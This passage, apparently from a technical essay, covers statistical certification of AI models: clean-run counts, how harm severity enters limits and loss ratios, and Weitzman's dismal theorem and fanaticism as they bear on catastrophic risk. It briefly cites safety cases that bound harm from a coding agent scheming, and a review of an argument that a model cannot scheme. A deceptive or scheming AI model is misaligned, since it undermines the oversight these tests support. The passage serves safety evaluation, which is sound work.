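As in the earlier table of clean trials, the number of test runs depends far more on how rare failures must be than on how much harm a false certification would do. Making the limit 10,000 times stricter multiplies the number of runs by about 10,000, while making a false certification 333,000 times worse multiplies it by about 13.

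Rarity also determines how many clean runs it takes to offset one harmful output. A single harmful output doubles the odds that the model is unsafe, and returning the odds to their previous level takes about 138 more clean runs in case A and 1.4 million in case B.

Requiring a clean record in case B also makes it hard for an acceptable model to pass. A model with a harm rate of half the limit completes 219 runs without a harm in case A about a third of the time, but it completes 27.6 million runs without a harm in case B only once in a million attempts. To pass this model 80 percent of the time in case B, the tester would need about 120 million runs and would have to allow up to 66 harms. A regulator probably wouldn't certify a model that had given usable weapons help 66 times, even if the calculation supported it.

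A perfect record would also not be enough if the test itself might be flawed. In the earlier example, a 1 percent chance of bad assumptions let unsafe models pass at least 0.5 percent of the time. If the odds that a model was unsafe started out even, no clean record could bring them below 1 in 200. Case B requires odds of 1 in a million, so the tester would have to reduce the chance of a bad assumption to about 2 in a million before more clean runs could help meet that requirement.

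### Where severity belongs

Case B counts the severity of the harm twice, once in the harm limit and again in the loss ratio, which determines δ. We can examine whether it should by looking at what happens when only one of them reflects severity.

If only δ changes with the severity of the harm, the limit for weapons help stays at 1 in 100 and the tester needs 2,743 clean runs. A model that gives such help once in 10,000 uses would pass 76 percent of the time. This would be the correct result, because the model is well under the limit. But with a million uses a day, it would help someone with a weapon 100 times. A smaller δ makes a model over the limit less likely to pass, but it doesn't fix a limit that is too high.

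A strict limit protects much more, even with an ordinary δ. If the limit is 1 failure in a million runs and the test requires 3 million clean runs, a model exactly at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing, while a model ten times over it has a chance of about 1 in 10 trillion. In the examples Koessler and colleagues collected, aviation and nuclear regulators also account for severity mainly by setting stricter limits.

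*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) takes the same approach in an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The safety case limits the probability of harm without human malice to 1 in 20,000, split equally between mistakes and scheming by the agent. If each half, 1 in 40,000, were a limit on the rate of harm per use, showing with 95 percent confidence that the agent met it would take about 120,000 runs without harm.

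A limit is useless, though, unless people agree on what counts as the harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises Google DeepMind for arguing that a model couldn't cause "severe harm" without formally defining the term or giving a scale of severity. Medical safety cases specify outcomes for patients, and car makers use scales of injury. In another paper, DeepMind researchers excluded harms that already happen regularly, such as a fatal car crash, and included the permanent destruction of humanity, but left open exactly where the threshold lies between them.

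Even a well-defined limit treats every model above it alike. Suppose two models fail the limit of 1 in a million, one with a harm rate of 2 in a million and the other with 1 in 1,000. Each would be used 10 million times. Assume also that one usable answer in 100,000 leads to an attack that kills 100,000 people.

| | Model at 2 in a million | Model at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable answers | 20 | 10,000 |
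| Expected attacks | 0.0002 | 0.1 |
| Expected deaths | 20 | 10,000 |

The second model is 500 times as dangerous, but a test with one fixed loss for false certification doesn't account for the difference. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), an untested proposal for evaluating AI systems, similarly calculates expected loss by multiplying the chance of a failure, the chance that the failure leads to harm once safeguards have acted, and the average severity of that harm. It handles misuse separately, starting with the chance that somebody attempts it, which can change after release because attackers respond to what the system will do.

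When the loss rises with the harm rate, it is also a mistake to count severity twice, once in the limit and again in the loss ratio. Suppose one usable answer about weapons cancels the benefit of a million ordinary uses, so that a model breaks even at a harm rate of 1 in a million, and suppose that rate is also the limit. Releasing a model at twice the limit then loses exactly twice as much as refusing a model at half the limit. This ratio stays at 2 however deadly the weapon is, because the limit already reflects the severity. For the ratio to be a million, the unsafe model would have to give weapons help in half of all uses, which a tester would notice within a few runs.

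With this proportional loss and every harm rate equally likely before testing, release is worthwhile after about a million clean runs. For insults, the same method requires 98 clean runs if one insult cancels the benefit of 100 uses. In both cases, a model whose harms exactly cancel its benefits has a 37 percent chance of passing. This high δ is acceptable because releasing such a model does no net damage.

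People who can't agree on a prior can still limit the expected number of harms. A model with harm rate p produces n clean runs with probability (1 − p)^n, so the expected number of harms per planned use is p(1 − p)^n, counting zero if the model fails the test. This is largest when p is about 1/n and never exceeds about 0.37/n, because models with high harm rates rarely pass and those with low rates do little damage. If a release for 10 million uses requires 3 million clean runs, the expected number of usable weapons answers is at most about 1.2, whatever the model's true harm rate. With the same testing, a release for a billion uses would raise this limit to about 120, so the amount of testing should grow with the planned use, which a fixed limit on the harm rate doesn't take into account.

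All this supports including severity in the loss first, then calculating the limit from the loss and the expected number of uses. δ should then reflect only what the limit leaves out. That may still be a lot, because losses aren't always proportional to the number of harms. Many people think that one attack killing 100,000 is worse than 100,000 separate deaths, and a society might never recover from a large enough attack. In such cases a higher loss ratio is reasonable, but whoever sets it should explain what it covers that the limit doesn't.

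Few benchmarks provide the information needed for this. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) surveyed 210 of them and found that only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical advice, does include severity in its loss, weighting mild, moderate and severe harms 1, 8 and 24. It chose these weights partly by searching for values that kept the ranking of models stable. That is sensible for ranking models, but it doesn't show that patients would accept 24 mild harms to avoid a severe one.

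Severity can also change while the number of failures stays the same. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training models to give a safe partial answer where they might otherwise refuse. When these models failed, their answers tended to be less detailed and less dangerous, which a count of failures would not show. The paper's four-level scale combines how bad a harm would be with how likely it is, so a tester who multiplied ratings on that scale by a separate estimate of likelihood would count likelihood twice.

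### Losses with no upper limit

The posterior-odds rule still works when the possible loss is very large, but it runs into a problem when the loss has no upper limit. If L were 1 followed by 100 zeros, case B would take about 460 million valid clean runs, only 17 times as many as before.

Let the loss from refusing a model be 1. Suppose the tester thinks that releasing it has a 1 in 10^6 chance of causing a loss of 10^6, a 1 in 10^7 chance of causing a loss of 10^7, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. If further testing made every probability a thousand times smaller, each possibility would add only 0.001, but the total would still be infinite. Under this rule, the tester therefore refuses the model whatever the test finds, and would refuse every other model with even a tiny chance of losses like these.

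Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that this can happen without anyone choosing such strange probabilities. He asked how much consumption people should give up now to guarantee one extra unit in about two centuries. Let Y be the logarithm of the ratio of consumption then to consumption now, so that a disaster makes Y very negative. The argument has four steps.

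1. An extra unit is worth more to people who have less. In the standard model its value is proportional to e^(−ηY), where η (eta) measures aversion to risk, so it rises exponentially as Y falls.
2. If Y follows a normal distribution with a known spread, the probability of a disaster shrinks even faster than this value rises, and the expected value is finite.
3. In practice, people have to estimate the spread from n observations. Allowing for errors in that estimate turns the normal distribution into Student's t, which has *fat tails*. The probability of a very bad outcome shrinks only as a power of its size.
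4. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the expected value is infinite for every finite n.

Weitzman then made the answer finite by assuming that consumption can't fall below some minimum, which he tied to the value that society puts on its own survival. His *dismal theorem* states that, for any fixed amount of data, the expected value grows without limit as the value of survival does. The data can't determine the answer because disasters are rare and a sample contains hardly any. The same is true in case B, where clean runs are evidence of how rarely a model helps with weapons but not of how many people an attack would kill.

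The choice of minimum greatly affects the result. In Weitzman's example, a catastrophe that ends life has a 0.5 percent chance of happening, and survival is worth 1,000 times a person's yearly consumption. People should then give up 83 percent of their consumption to remove the risk. If survival is worth 100 times yearly consumption, roughly what studies find for one person's life, the same formula gives 33 percent. Weitzman thought the multiple for a whole civilisation was probably much higher than 100, but he didn't claim to know it.

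He also didn't think the theorem applied to every risk. If a harm, such as an insult, can affect only a small part of what people have, the loss is limited. He worried less about large asteroids than about the climate, because astronomers know roughly how often asteroids hit the Earth. Nobody has a comparable record for AI models that help with weapons.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem holds only if the tails are very fat or people are extremely averse to risk. He also noted that the theorem doesn't include a choice between policies. If no policy can prevent the worst outcomes, they shouldn't affect the decision, however bad they are. For an AI model, the relevant loss is what release adds. If an attacker could get the same help from a model that is already public, the chance of an attack is much the same whether or not the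 new model is released, and most of the loss cancels out when the two options are compared.

### Fanaticism and the alternatives to it

Nordhaus also gave an example that many people find absurd. Suppose a deadly asteroid might hit the Earth, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. Under the utility function in the theorem, society should pay even if the probability of a collision is 1 in 10^1,000,000. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning *fanaticism*, the view that people should accept any finite loss to avoid a tiny probability of a bad enough outcome. A fanatical regulator would give up every benefit of AI to avoid the smallest chance of a large enough disaster.

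There is a serious argument for fanaticism. Most people would accept a slightly higher chance of a disaster if the disaster became much less severe. Someone who makes this trade repeatedly ends up preferring a near-certain moderate disaster to a tiny chance of an enormous one. They can avoid that conclusion only by refusing one of the trades, each of which looks reasonable, or by giving up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

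*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) adds that people who reject fanaticism must sometimes let distant events they can't affect, such as those in ancient Egypt, change how they rank their options. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett) replies that some of the arguments for fanaticism defeat only the less plausible moderate views, and that others are equally a problem for fanatics. Tarsney (2026) takes a middle position, on which rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most sweeping versions of either view. If that is right, a regulator can't use decision theory alone to decide how much weight to give a tiny chance of disaster.

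One way to avoid the problem is to use a *bounded utility function*, which limits how bad any outcome can be. In the endless series above, a maximum loss of 10^9 times the loss from refusal gives an expected loss of about 4.1 times the loss from refusal. If testing made every probability ten times smaller, this would fall to 0.41 and the model could be released. With a maximum of 10^20, the same testing would reduce the expected loss only from 15.1 to 1.5, and the tester should still refuse. Weitzman's complaint about arbitrary limits also applies here, although the maximum has to change enormously to change the decision. The other drawback is that losses near the maximum all count about the same. A regulator whose maximum was a billion deaths would rate an attack that killed everybody as no worse than one that killed a billion people.

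Another way is to set a fixed limit on the probability of a catastrophe, as aviation and nuclear regulators do, without estimating how large the loss would be. The limit must be above zero, because no finite test can show that a probability is zero, and a regulator who insisted on zero would again refuse everything. Weitzman objected to a related practice in economics, ignoring any outcome whose probability is below some cut-off. He thought it wrong to treat a probability as zero because it is small and hard to estimate. A fixed limit avoids this problem if the regulator adds up the small risks. If 1,000 models each have a 1 in a million chance of causing a disaster, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1 in 1,000.

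Srivastava's proposal uses fixed limits alongside expected loss, so a low average loss doesn't make a prohibited or irreversible harm acceptable. It also requires testers to describe what would happen in a severe but plausible scenario, but not to estimate its probability.

The last reply is that rejecting a model can also be catastrophic. Rejecting a safe model might mean losing help in stopping a pandemic, or leaving the market to a less careful developer. Weitzman raised the same issue about climate change. He asked whether taking his theorem too literally would "freeze all progress", and how to compare the worst outcomes of warming with those of remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering.

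If the loss from refusal is finite, it only changes L. Making a false refusal 1,000 times worse in case B lowers the loss ratio from a million to 1,000 and halves the number of clean runs needed, from 27.6 million to 13.8 million, so a lot of testing is still required. If the possible losses on both sides are infinite, expected loss can't compare them. A developer who cites a tiny chance that the model will save civilisation is then using the same fanatical reasoning as a regulator who cites a tiny chance that the model will destroy it.

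The two mistakes also differ in how easily people can correct them. A developer that withholds a model today can release it next month, but nobody can take back weapon instructions that a model has already given out. Delay is therefore a good reason for less testing only if the model might prevent a disaster that could happen during the test. A developer who makes this argument should name the disaster, and say how likely it is to happen during the test and how much the model would reduce the risk.
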